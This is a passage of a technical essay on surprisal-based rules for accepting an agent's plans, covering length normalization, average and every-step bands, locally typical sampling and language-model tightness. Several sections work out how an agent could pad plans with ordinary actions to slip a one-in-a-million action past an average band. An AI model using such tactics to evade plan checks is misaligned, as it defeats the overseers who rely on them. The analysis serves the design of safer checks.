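| Total surprisal | 24.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Divided by length | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the outputs were empty at a beam width of 1,000. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the uncorrected system's score by 21 BLEU points on the whole test set, but by fewer than 2 points on sentences of up to ten words. Either correction removed nearly all of the loss.

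The word reward needs tuning, since varying it between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 5 points on German–English. Murray and Chiang used about 1,000 sentences for each language pair, raising the reward when outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. The best value for Russian–English fell from 0.716 at beam width 10 to 0.562 at width 1,000. At width 10, French–English needed a reward of 1.20 and English–French only 0.353, although the two systems had the same design and training data. Murray and Chiang also considered tuning Google's exponent, α, in the same way, but found that the procedure drives it to infinity.

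In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, Shaham and Levy (2021) ranked candidates by total surprisal during beam search and used the average only to choose among the finished ones. This raised BLEU from 11.8 to 38.3 for English–French at a width of 320, and from 5.3 to 34.2 for a German–English system that writes one character at a time. The good translations were therefore already in the beam, but total surprisal had ranked them below worse ones. The English–French score was still below the 41.1 reached with a width of 4.

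Stahlberg and Byrne object that such corrections have no justification in probability theory and often work only at the beam width they were tuned for. The second objection applies more to the word reward than to division by length, which has no setting to tune and kept Russian–English translation quality steady up to a beam width of 150. The first objection matters more for a planner. A plan's probability can be calculated from a total surprisal of 39 bits, but not from an average of 1.95 bits per step unless the plan's length is also known.

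### Minimizing the average with no maximum length

In the example model, the least surprising action is always A, so the plan with the lowest average at any given length is a row of A's followed by the end symbol. With n actions, its average is

(1.07n + 4.32) / (n + 1) = 1.07 + 3.25 / (n + 1) bits

| Number of A's | Average surprisal (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 1.37 |
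| 100 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 |

The end symbol is the most surprising step, and adding A's spreads its 4.32 bits over more steps. The average keeps falling toward 1.07 bits without reaching it, so every finished plan has a higher average than some longer one, and no finished plan is best. Only an unending row of A's, which has probability zero, averages exactly 1.07 bits. Minimizing the average therefore leads to a plan that never stops, instead of the empty plan that minimized total surprisal.

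No word reward r favors a plan of moderate length. It gives one of these two extremes, depending on its size, because each additional A changes the score by 1.07 − r bits. If r is below 1.07, every action makes the score worse, and the empty plan is best. If r is above 1.07, every additional A improves the score, and again no finished plan is best. If r is exactly −log₂ 0.475, or about 1.07 bits, all rows of A's tie with the empty plan.

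With a bounded reward above 1.07 bits, each A improves the score until the plan has l steps and worsens it after that. If l is 20, the best-scoring plan is a row of nineteen A's. The designer therefore chooses the length directly by setting l, and the model's probabilities determine only which actions the plan contains.

An exponent below one also leads to a finite plan. Dividing the total by m^α makes four A's the best plan when α is 0.6, six when it is 0.7 and 26 when it is 0.9. At α = 1 the rule becomes division by length, and no finished plan is best. But under Google's full formula, which adds 5 to the length, the empty plan wins for every α from 0 to 1, including the small values that work well in translation. For any α above 1, a long enough row of A's beats every shorter plan, which would lead to endless plans.

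### Why translations do not run on forever

The translation programs used some of these scores and still produced outputs of about the right length. One reason is that once a model has translated the whole source sentence, the end symbol becomes very likely and any other continuation has high surprisal. If the end symbol has a probability of 99% at that point, continuing adds at least 6.6 bits. In the example model, continuing adds 0.07 bits at every point, because nothing in the model represents a finished job.

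The size of the word rewards supports this explanation. In Shi, Xiao and Knight's German–English system, correct translations had an average log-probability of about −0.4 to −0.5 per token. In Murray and Chiang's German–English system, the rewards were between 0.57 and 0.67. If the two systems are comparable and both papers use natural logarithms, as is usual, the reward exceeded the surprisal of a typical token. In the example model, a reward larger than the surprisal of the next action leads to endless plans. Yet the translations stayed between 1.00 and 1.02 times the human length, probably because the model gave very low probability to tokens after a natural ending.

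But one high-surprisal step also affects the average less and less as predictable words follow it, and the programs had a second safeguard, a maximum length. When Google's decoder did not prune weak candidates, it stopped at twice the length of the source. In *Best-First Beam Search*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) count only outputs below a maximum length as valid, to make sure the search terminates. They also point out that, with this limit, the plain word reward is a bounded reward whose bound equals the maximum length.

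The stopping rule that Yang and colleagues use for averages needs a maximum length too. Suppose an unfinished candidate has a total surprisal of s so far, and no output may exceed R steps. Even if its remaining steps added no surprisal, its average could not fall below s / R. The search can therefore stop once the lowest s / R among unfinished candidates is at least as high as the lowest average among finished ones. As R grows, s / R shrinks toward zero, so without a maximum length the search could never stop. Yang and colleagues used the predicted length of the translation as R.

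Even Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search with length normalization covered only a limited range of lengths. It keeps a separate threshold for each length, starting at the total surprisal that would give a translation of that length the same average as the beam search output. Longer translations get proportionally higher thresholds. Because each length has its own threshold, the program needs a list of lengths to examine, and their example is a range from zero to 1.2 times the length of the source sentence. The outputs were only slightly longer than the human translations. If most of them had reached such a limit, they would probably have been longer, so the source sentence seems to have restrained their length as well. However, none of these experiments minimized the average without a limit on length.

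A planner may or may not have an equivalent of the source sentence. An instruction to fetch five buckets, unlike an instruction to keep the cauldron full, gives the plan a natural end, and a good model of people would assign a high stop probability after the fifth bucket.

### The average band

An average band with a tolerance of 0.25 bits accepts any plan that averages between 1.70 and 2.20 bits per step, so it does not reward the agent for a low average.

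An ordinary plan with n actions has an average of

1.82 + 2.50 / (n + 1) bits

This falls inside the band for every n from 6 upward. Shorter ordinary plans fail because the end symbol's high surprisal is averaged over too few steps. A plan with 400 ordinary actions averages 1.83 bits, and an unending ordinary plan averages 1.82, so both pass. Yet the reference distribution produces plans of 400 or more actions with probability only 0.95^400, about 1.2 in a billion. The average barely reflects how unlikely it is for a plan to continue through hundreds of chances to end, because each continuation adds so little surprisal.

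The band accepts a larger share of long plans than of short ones. Among plans from the example model, it accepts 45% of those with six actions, about 86% of those with 20 and about 97% of those with 100. A few B's or C's in the wrong proportion can move a short plan's average a long way, but such differences tend to cancel out in a long plan. The band rejects a little over a third of all plans the model produces, and about nine in ten of those have 20 actions or fewer, whereas the cap of 80 bits rejected mostly long plans.

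Tightening the tolerance does not limit the length of the agent's plans. As an ordinary plan gets longer, its average surprisal settles at 1.82 bits per step, which is 0.12 below the expected value (calculated from unrounded figures), because a long plan contains fewer end symbols per step than the model's output as a whole. With a tolerance of 0.1, the band therefore accepts ordinary plans only if they have between 11 and 99 actions. But the agent can get a longer plan accepted by replacing an A with a C about once every 75 actions, which adds enough surprisal to bring the average back inside the band.

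The lower edge of the band does exclude the plain version of the broom's plan. If fetching a bucket is action A, the band with a tolerance of 0.25 accepts a row of two, three or four buckets and nothing longer, since a longer row has too little surprisal per step. A typical set excludes the all-heads sequence for the same reason. But a plan can easily get around this exclusion by repeating "A, A, C". Two-thirds of its actions still add water to the cauldron, yet its long-run average is 1.74 bits, and it passes at any length from six actions upward, even if it never ends.

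### Strange actions in long plans

The tolerance of an average band is an allowance per step, and the agent can spend the whole plan's allowance in one place. Suppose a plan has n ordinary actions, the end symbol and one strange action with a surprisal of E bits. It has n + 2 steps and passes the upper edge of the band if

(1.82n + 4.32 + E) / (n + 2) ≤ 2.20

Solving for E, with less rounding, gives

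E ≤ 0.375n + 0.08

Each ordinary action has 0.375 bits less surprisal than the upper edge allows, which offsets part of the strange action's surprisal. A 20-bit action, which has a probability of about one in a million, needs 54 ordinary actions around it, so it passes once the plan has 55 actions. A 40-bit action passes at 108 actions, so doubling the surprisal roughly doubles the length the plan needs.

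An agent that chooses its padding can do this with far fewer actions, because A is less surprising than the ordinary mix of actions and each A leaves about 1.12 bits unused.

| Actions in the plan, including the strange one | Largest strange action if the others are ordinary (bits) | Largest strange action if the others are all A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 | 21.4 |
| 55 | 20.3 | 60.8 |
| 108 | 40.2 | 120.4 |
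| 400 | 149.7 | 448.9 |

Each additional ordinary step leaves more room for a strange action under the average band, whereas every additional step left less room under the 80-bit cap. A plan with a little over 200 ordinary actions can contain a stranger action than the cap would ever allow. In an unending plan, any finite number of strange actions does not affect the average, whatever their surprisal. The agent could even keep taking strange actions indefinitely, since a plan with one 20-bit action after every 48 ordinary ones stays within the band.

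Dividing by the number of steps gives an agent a reason to make its plans longer. If the solution it wants depends on an action with 40 bits of surprisal, a short version fails, but the same solution passes if the agent adds enough unneeded ordinary steps. The agent has this reason even if it values long plans only because they let it take strange actions.

The lower edge can make matters worse by letting a plan pass because it includes a strange action. A row of 33 A's averages 1.17 bits and fails. If the agent adds one 20-bit action, the average rises to 1.71 bits and the plan passes. The rule would thus reject 33 buckets of water but accept 33 buckets plus an act that people would perform about one time in a million. The agent could also raise the average enough with a few well-placed C's, so it isn't forced to do anything so odd, but the rule accepts either plan.

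### Averages over reasoning traces

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Think with Confidence* that averaging a language model's confidence over a whole reasoning trace can hide a breakdown at one point in the reasoning. In the method they study, a model writes many separate solutions, or traces, to the same problem and then takes a majority vote on the answer. They try to improve the vote by discarding traces in which the model seemed unsure. Earlier work had averaged confidence over the whole trace, and they propose measuring it over parts of the trace instead.

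Their measure of confidence differs from surprisal. At each position, they take the most probable candidate tokens, average the logarithms of their probabilities and reverse the sign. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, since the others are then very improbable. It measures how concentrated the model's prediction was, whichever token the model then wrote. An improbable token drawn from a confident prediction would have a high surprisal but leave this measure unchanged. The experiments therefore test how averaging affects a signal spread over thousands of steps, and give only indirect evidence about surprisal.

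Fu and colleagues tested five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, in 23 combinations of model and test. For each problem, they generated 4,096 traces, drew 512 of them at random, kept the 10% with the highest confidence, and chose an answer by a vote weighted by confidence. They repeated the draw 64 times. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all 23 combinations.

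| How the traces were scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No scoring, majority vote of all 512 | 83.0% |
| Average over the whole trace | 83.9% |
| Least confident window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Least confident window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Last 10% of the trace | 84.6% |
| First 10% of the trace | 81.9% |

The local measures do better than the average by less than one percentage point, except for the shortest window, which does worse. The difference looks much larger in the paper's main comparison, which uses the local measures to discard 90% of the traces but uses the average only to weight the votes. In that comparison, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one mathematics competition, the average scores 69.9% and the last 2,048 tokens score 83.9%. Most of the improvement in this case came from the filtering, since the average reaches 84.3% when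 it is also used to select the top 10% of traces.

In some cases the average failed badly. On the same competition, a majority vote among traces from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was right 92.9% of the time. Keeping only the traces with the highest average confidence lowered this to 80.3%. Selecting traces by the confidence of their least confident 2,048-token window instead gave 92.0%, still slightly below the plain vote. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

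A later experiment gives clearer evidence that averaging discards information. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a trace's answer was right from its sequence of confidence values alone. They used three sets of 1,200 questions and 128 traces per question, all from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and tested the network on questions it had not seen in training. They compared it with the plain average over the same final stretch of the trace, varying the length of that stretch from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

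The network separated right from wrong answers better than the average at every length. As the stretch grew, the network kept improving before it leveled off, while the average often improved only up to a moderate length and then stayed flat or got worse. Windows of 64 tokens near the end of a trace were generally more informative than earlier ones. This fits with dilution, since adding many uninformative values to an average can obscure the informative ones. The comparison somewhat favors the network, which learned from labeled right and wrong answers, while the average had no training. But both received the same numbers, so averaging discarded useful information.

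In both experiments the model wrote its traces without optimizing for any particular average, so the small loss Fu and colleagues measured on such traces is weak evidence about an agent that searches among plans and benefits from whatever the average hides.

A program can check a model's confidence over the latest window while the model is still writing, but it can compute an average over the whole trace only at the end. Fu and colleagues used 16 complete traces per problem to set a threshold, then stopped any new trace whose confidence over the latest window fell below it. They also stopped generating traces once the answers largely agreed. With GPT-OSS-120B on a 2025 mathematics competition, this reduced the number of tokens by 84.7%, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

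A planner with an average band cannot reject plans early in this way. A plan that opens with a 20-bit action starts far above the band but can still pass if 54 ordinary actions follow. The planner therefore cannot judge the plan until it is complete, and by then an agent that acts as it plans would already have taken the strange action.

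## Requiring every step to be close to its expected surprisal

An every-step band compares each step's surprisal with the surprisal expected at that point, so later ordinary steps cannot make up for a strange one, as they can with an average band. Researchers have tried this condition in text generation and measured how often human writing meets it.

### The locally typical set

Let sₜ be the surprisal of step t given the steps before it, and Hₜ the entropy of that step given the same steps. Meister and colleagues define the locally typical set as all sequences of exactly T steps in which every step satisfies

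| sₜ − Hₜ | < ε

An every-step band applies this condition to plans of any length.

If the steps are independent and identically distributed, every locally typical sequence also belongs to the typical set with the same tolerance. The proof is short. In this case Hₜ has the same value H at every step, and H is also the entropy rate. Each of the T deviations is smaller than ε in absolute value, so their absolute values add up to less than Tε. Positive and negative deviations partly cancel when summed, so the sum cannot be larger than that:

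| Σ (sₜ − H) | ≤ Σ | sₜ − H | < Tε

If the surprisal of every step is within ε of its expected value, the total over T steps is within Tε of its expected value, and dividing by T shows that the average surprisal is within ε of H. In the example model, the actions A, B and C deviate from the expected 1.95 bits by −0.875, 0.125 and 1.125 bits. The absolute deviations add up to 2.125 bits, but the signed deviations partly cancel and sum to 0.375 bits. The converse does not hold, since a typical sequence can contain one very surprising step that many others offset.

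When steps depend on one another, Hₜ varies along the sequence. The same argument then shows only that the average surprisal is close to the average Hₜ along that sequence, which may be far from the entropy rate. The chess king that shuttles between two edge squares is an example. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets are not strongly related in general.

For language models, the average along the sequence is the better benchmark. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that a long text generated by a language model almost certainly has an average surprisal close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text. The proof assumes only that no possible token has a probability below some fixed minimum, so it doesn't require independence or stationarity. If a designer used this benchmark for the average band,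 any plan that passed the every-step band would also pass the average band at the same tolerance.

### Locally typical sampling

The sampling method adjusts the width of the band at each step. The user sets a share of probability, τ, and the program chooses each token as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. Sort the tokens by how far their surprisal is from that entropy, closest first.
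3. Take tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to at least τ.
4. Rescale these probabilities to sum to one and draw a token.

In the example model, the sorted list is B, A, C and D (tied), and the end symbol. With τ = 0.2, the program keeps only B, which has probability 0.2375. With τ = 0.7 it keeps A and B, and with τ = 0.9 it keeps all four actions.

The strictest of these settings drops A, the most probable action. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a simpler case, with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy is 1.57 bits, and the surprisals of the two less probable tokens are closer to it, so any τ up to 0.6 excludes the most probable token. In 2.8 million steps logged from current open models, the paper found that τ = 0.2 would exclude the most probable token 8.8% of the time. That token is usually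 kept because a model is often nearly certain of the next token, and then both the entropy and the token's surprisal are close to zero.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with a fixed tolerance instead of τ, and notes that the tolerance is hard to tune. A fixed tolerance can also exclude every action, as a tolerance of 0.1 bits does in the example model, whereas the sampler always keeps at least one.

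### How closely human text follows the condition

The method draws on psycholinguistic research suggesting that speakers avoid words that carry very much or very little information. Meister and colleagues also argue that very predictable words in the second half of a sentence do not make up for a nearly impossible word in the first half, which is an objection to averaging. They hypothesize that human text tends to stay within the locally typical set. To test this, they measured how far each token's surprisal was from its expected value in human-written texts from three generation tasks. The deviations peak sharply near zero.

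The centering is weak evidence, because deviations from the expected value would average zero for any text that followed the model's probabilities. The sharp peak is more informative, but it describes single tokens, whereas a text belongs to the locally typical set only if every token is inside the band.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured what share of human-written tokens locally typical sampling would exclude. They used 5,261 human texts (fiction, encyclopedia articles and news) and five open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. On average, the sampler excluded 54.9% of the tokens at τ = 0.2, 8.8% at τ = 0.9 and 4.7% at τ = 0.95.

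### Ratings of stories and summaries

In 2022, Meister and colleagues tested the sampler on GPT-2, which wrote stories from prompts, and BART, which summarized news articles. Both models are very small by 2026 standards. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 texts from 1 to 5. The repetition score measures how often tokens repeat recent ones, so lower is better.

The table compares the sampler with several alternatives. Plain sampling draws from the model's full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. Mirostat steers the text toward a fixed average surprisal. The story results are for the larger of two GPT-2 models.

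| Method | Stories: repetition | Stories: rating | Summaries: repetition | Summaries: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.28 | 4.12 | 0.13 | 4.31 |
| Plain sampling | 0.26 | 4.13 | 0.14 | 4.29 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.35 | 4.13 | 0.16 | 4.31 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 0.35 | 4.09 | 0.17 | 4.26 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 0.30 | 4.13 | 0.15 | 4.26 |
| Mirostat | 0.34 | 4.12 | – | – |
| Beam search, width 5 | – | – | 0.14 | 4.35 |
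| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 4.15 | 0.14 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 4.13 | 0.15 | 4.32 |

The ratings differ little between methods, with standard errors of 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, and even the human-written texts do not stand out. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k sampling, but about as much as nucleus sampling at 0.95, and plain sampling produced the least in the stories. Locally typical sampling has a clearer advantage in consistency, because its repetition changed little with τ, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling produced repetitive stories.

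The strictest setting, τ = 0.2, received the best story rating but the worst scores on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones. It scored 0.78 for stories and 0.72 for summaries, while every other method scored at least 0.88. A narrow band can apparently produce texts that are good individually but noticeably different from human writing as a collection.

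### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies give little reason to prefer the method. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that it excluded the same share of human tokens as nucleus sampling when both kept the same share of the probability. In a further test with two models, simple classifiers could tell its output from human text about as easily as they could tell the output of nucleus sampling. Rules that exclude only tokens below a minimum probability kept more of the human tokens. With a minimum of 0.0003 (a surprisal of 11.7 bits), such a rule excluded 4.2% of them.

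Many developers of new samplers no longer compare them with locally typical sampling. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) both tested newer models, including Llama 3, but left it out of their baselines. Sen, Sengupta and Dasgupta (2025), in *Advancing Decoding Strategies*, returned to stories and summaries with a modified version that also scores how well a token's meaning fits the context. They report less repetition and better fluency than with existing samplers. They also criticize the original for sometimes choosing less meaningful tokens when the context is ambiguous.

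Small differences between samplers are also unreliable. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the benchmark advantage of min-p, a popular newer sampler, disappeared when researchers tried equally many settings for each sampler. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of sampler settings (none of them locally typical) on school mathematics problems, and no pair differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. So a lead of 0.02 rating points on GPT-2 stories is no basis for choosing a rule for plans.

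### A limit on every action

The every-step band still has a clear advantage over the other two rules because it limits the surprisal of each action. With a tolerance of 1.2 bits in the example model, each action can have at most 3.15 bits of surprisal, so its probability must be at least 11%. The band therefore rejects a 20-bit action in a plan of any length, whereas the average band and the 80-bit cap can both allow one.

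The planner can also apply the test before it acts. The test doesn't depend on how the plan ends, so the planner can reject a strange action as soon as the agent proposes it.

The limit on a step's surprisal varies with the situation. If people choose among 1,024 equally likely options at some step, each option has a surprisal of 10 bits, which equals the expected value, so every option passes at any tolerance. If people do the same thing 99% of the time, the expected surprisal is only 0.08 bits. Not doing it has a surprisal of 6.64 bits and fails at any tolerance below 6.56 bits. The limit is therefore strictest where people are most predictable, which helps catch plans that skip routine precautions. If nearly everyone turns off the tap before leaving, a plan that leaves it running fails at that step, however ordinary the other steps are.

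### Narrow bands reject ordinary long plans

This requirement is a problem for long plans, because one step outside the band is enough to reject the whole plan. In the example model, the end symbol's surprisal is 2.37 bits above the expected value, so it fails at every tolerance in the table below. The figures are therefore for a test applied only to the actions.

| Tolerance (bits) | Actions allowed | Share of the model's 20-action plans that pass | Share of its 100-action plans that pass |
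|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | B | one in a trillion | practically none |
| 1 | A, B | 0.3% | one in 3 trillion |
| 1.2 | A, B, C, D | all | all |

At a tolerance of 1 bit, the band excludes C and D, whose surprisal is 1.125 bits above the expected value. Both are ordinary actions. Together they make up a quarter of all actions, so a 20-action plan contains about five of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. The agent can still find long plans that pass, but they consist entirely of A's and B's, so it has no passing plan for a job that needs even one C.

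The same thing happens whenever the band excludes steps that the reference distribution regularly produces. If each step has an independent probability q of falling outside the band, a plan of n steps passes with probability (1 − q)^n. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured an exclusion rate of 4.7% at τ = 0.95, which would let fewer than 1% of 100-token human passages pass. At τ = 0.9 the rate was 8.8%, and about one in 10,000 would pass. These figures are rough because, as the researchers caution, the exclusions may not be independent. If the excluded tokens cluster in certain passages, more of the other passages would pass.

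A text generator doesn't have this problem because it draws a different token and continues, while a filter on finished plans has to discard the entire plan.

### Wide bands let small deviations add up

Raising the tolerance from 1 to 1.2 bits admits all four actions, but then the band no longer restricts how the agent combines them. An endless row of A's passes, and so does an endless mixture of C's and D's. Each A is 0.875 bits below the expected surprisal and each C or D is 1.125 bits above it. Nothing in the rule requires these deviations to balance, so the total grows in proportion to the number of actions:

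| Actions | Total deviation, ordinary mix (bits) | Total deviation, all A (bits) | Total deviation, only C and D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.5 | −17.5 | +22.5 |
| 100 | −12.5 | −87.5 | +112.5 |
| 400 | −50 | −350 | +450 |

The ordinary mix also drifts slightly, because these rows of actions contain no end symbol, but the other two columns drift seven and nine times as fast. An average band with a tolerance of 0.25 bits rejects both of those plans at all three lengths. This is consistent with the proof that the every-step band is stricter, because the proof compares the two bands at equal tolerances, and the every-step band needs a tolerance of at least 1.125 bits to admit the model's own actions.

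Such a plan can be harmful even though each of its steps is common. If A is fetching another bucket, the broom's plan passes at any length. If C is carrying on without checking the water level, which people do about one time in eight, a plan that does so every time also passes. People would find any one of these omissions normal, but they would hardly ever skip the check every time.

Mudireddy and colleagues found a similar drift in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it scored an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* that it had evidently memorized. The model gave the excerpt's tokens an average probability of about 99%. The excerpt's average surprisal was still several standard deviations below the expected value, because a text drawn at random from the same probabilities would occasionally have contained an unlikely token. They estimate that such a text would depart from the excerpt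 after about 100 tokens.

Honest human work can also drift from its expected surprisal. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had an average surprisal several standard deviations above the expected value under Llama. The sum of the deviations can therefore show that a plan is unlike the model's own output, but not whether the plan is bad or the model is a poor match for the person who wrote it.

A fixed band on each step therefore either rejects nearly all long plans that the reference distribution produces or lets small deviations in one direction accumulate, and a narrow band can do both. Suppose that at each of 1,000 independent steps people do the usual thing 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. With a tolerance between 0.07 and 6.56 bits, the band accepts only the plan that does the usual thing every time. People would complete all 1,000 steps that way about once in 23,000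 attempts, and the plan's total surprisal is 66 bits below the expected total. With a tolerance above 6.56 bits, the band accepts every plan, including one that does the unusual thing 1,000 times in a row and has a total surprisal about 6,560 bits above the expected total.

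## The decision to stop

Each step of a long plan involves the same small deviation, which is continuing when the plan could have ended. To reach its 200th action, a plan must continue 200 times in a row. None of the three rules singles out this run of continuations, and its probability can be tiny even when each continuation is nearly certain.

### From stop probabilities to length

Let sₜ be the stop probability at draw t, given that the plan has not ended earlier. A plan has at least n actions if it continues at each of the first n draws:

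P(at least n actions) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

In the example model every stop probability is 0.05, so the product is 0.95ⁿ.

| Actions | Chance that a plan gets this far | Surprisal of all continuations (bits) | Total surprisal of an ordinary plan of this length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 1.5 | 41 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.4 | 187 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 14.8 | 369 |

Only 3.5 plans in 100,000 reach 200 actions, but each continuation adds only 0.07 bits of surprisal. All 200 continuations make up 4% of the plan's total surprisal, because nearly all of it comes from which actions the plan contains. Replacing seven or eight A's with C's would add as much surprisal as all 200 continuations.

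The stop probability can change over the course of a plan. After a given sequence of actions, it equals the probability that the plan is exactly that sequence, divided by the probability that a plan starts with it. A designer who knows how long people's plans run can therefore calculate it. If people always take 200 actions to do a job, the stop probability is zero for the first 200 draws and one at the next. Reaching 200 actions then adds no surprisal, and a 201st action is impossible.

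An every-step band catches an overlong plan only where the reference distribution gives stopping a high probability. Suppose that from some point on, people are equally likely to stop or to take one more action, chosen in the usual proportions. The probability of continuing 20 more times is about one in a million. But at each step, action A has a surprisal of 2 bits, close to the expected value of 1.875 bits, so the band accepts A each time.

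### When a model can run forever

As n grows, the product above either shrinks to zero or levels off at some positive value. If it levels off, the model has a positive probability of never ending. A step-by-step model is called tight if that probability is zero. Meister and colleagues give the exact condition: a model is tight if and only if the stop probability is one at some draw, or the stop probabilities of all draws add up to infinity. (When the stop probability depends on the earlier steps, sₜ is its average over all beginnings that are still unfinished, weighted by their probability.)

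Each factor 1 − s is at most e^(−s), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the stop probabilities, which makes it zero when the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the stop probabilities from some draw onward add up to less than one half. The chance of ending from that draw onward cannot exceed their sum, so at least half of the plans that get that far never end.

Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single action and a stop probability of 1/2^(t+1) at draw t. The stop probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The chance of still going is 75% after one draw, 66% after two, 62% after three and 60% after four, and it settles at about 58%. Stopping is possible at every draw, but a plan still going after ten draws has less than one chance in 2,000 of ever ending. The model has only one action, so 58% is the probability of a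 single unending plan, whose total surprisal is 0.79 bits. That plan would pass any limit on total surprisal of 1 bit or more.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) treat the problem more generally in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* and show that a positive stop probability at every draw is neither necessary nor sufficient for tightness. The table combines their cases with the two above.

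| Stop probability at draw t | Sum over all draws | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the example model) | infinite | 0 |
| 0.1 at even draws, 0 at odd draws | infinite | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2^(t+1) | 0.5 | 58% |
| 1/(eᵗ + 1), counting from t = 0 | 0.96 | 30% |

The third case shows that tightness does not guarantee a finite average length. With a stop probability of 1/(t + 1), the chance of reaching n actions is 1/(n + 1), so every plan ends eventually. But one plan in 201 has at least 200 actions, and the average length is infinite.

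A model can also leak probability to infinite sequences through a trap, a state from which it can never reach an ending. In another of their examples, a process writes a's, and at each draw it ends with probability 0.1 or switches to b with probability 0.2. After a b it can neither end nor return to a, so two-thirds of its sequences never end. They prove that a model with a finite number of states is tight exactly when it can reach an ending from every state it can enter.

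They also prove that every Transformer language model is tight. The numbers inside the network stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so the stop probability at each step never falls below some positive minimum, and the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite. But that minimum can be extremely low. A minimum of one in a billion guarantees that the text ends but allows an average length of a billion steps.

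### Rules that delete the end symbol

A tight reference distribution can still produce endless plans if the agent draws its steps under a rule that drops improbable ones. In the example model, the probabilities of the four actions add up to exactly 0.95, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps them and drops the end symbol. Locally typical sampling with τ = 0.95 also drops it, because its surprisal is the furthest from the expected value. Both methods then rescale the actions to probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The stop probability is now zero at every draw, and the plan never ends, although the reference distribution ends every plan, after 19 actions on average. (Some definitions require the total to exceed the threshold, which would save the end symbol at exactly 0.95. Any lower threshold removes it under either definition.)

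The every-step band can have the same effect as a filter. A tolerance of 1.2 bits allows all four actions but not the end symbol, so if the band also applies to the end symbol, it rejects every finished plan and accepts every endless one.

The end symbol is vulnerable to truncation because it appears only once per plan, or once in every 1,000 steps if plans average that length. This rarity does no harm when a job has a natural end, because nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only the end symbol once its probability reaches 95%. But for an open-ended job, a model may spread the stop probability thinly over many steps, and truncation can remove it from all of them.

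### What Welleck and colleagues proved and measured

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that this problem affects neural language models. They call a model consistent if it is tight, meaning that it produces endless sequences with probability zero. A decoding algorithm chooses tokens using a model's probabilities. It is incomplete if it chooses from only some of the tokens at each step, and it is consistent with respect to a consistent model if it also produces endless sequences from that model with probability zero.

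Welleck and colleagues prove that some consistent model yields an endless sequence, with probability one, under any decoding algorithm that always excludes at least the least probable token. Their proof constructs a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The network always ranks the end symbol last but keeps its probability above a positive floor. Sampling from the full distribution therefore ends with probability one, while greedy search, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling can all run forever. The example model behaves the same way. The theorem shows only that such models exist, so the researchers also measured how often trained models failed to stop.

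Researchers gave two kinds of recurrent network the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence.

| Method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM (a recurrent network with better memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy search | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
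| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

GPT-2, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, reached a lower limit of 500 tokens in 37.9% of cases under greedy search, though some of those texts might have ended soon afterward. The results support the theorem, since the models always stopped when decoding excluded no tokens and usually failed to stop more often when it excluded more. But the rates are out of date, because these models were tiny and few people now generate long texts with greedy search.

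### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

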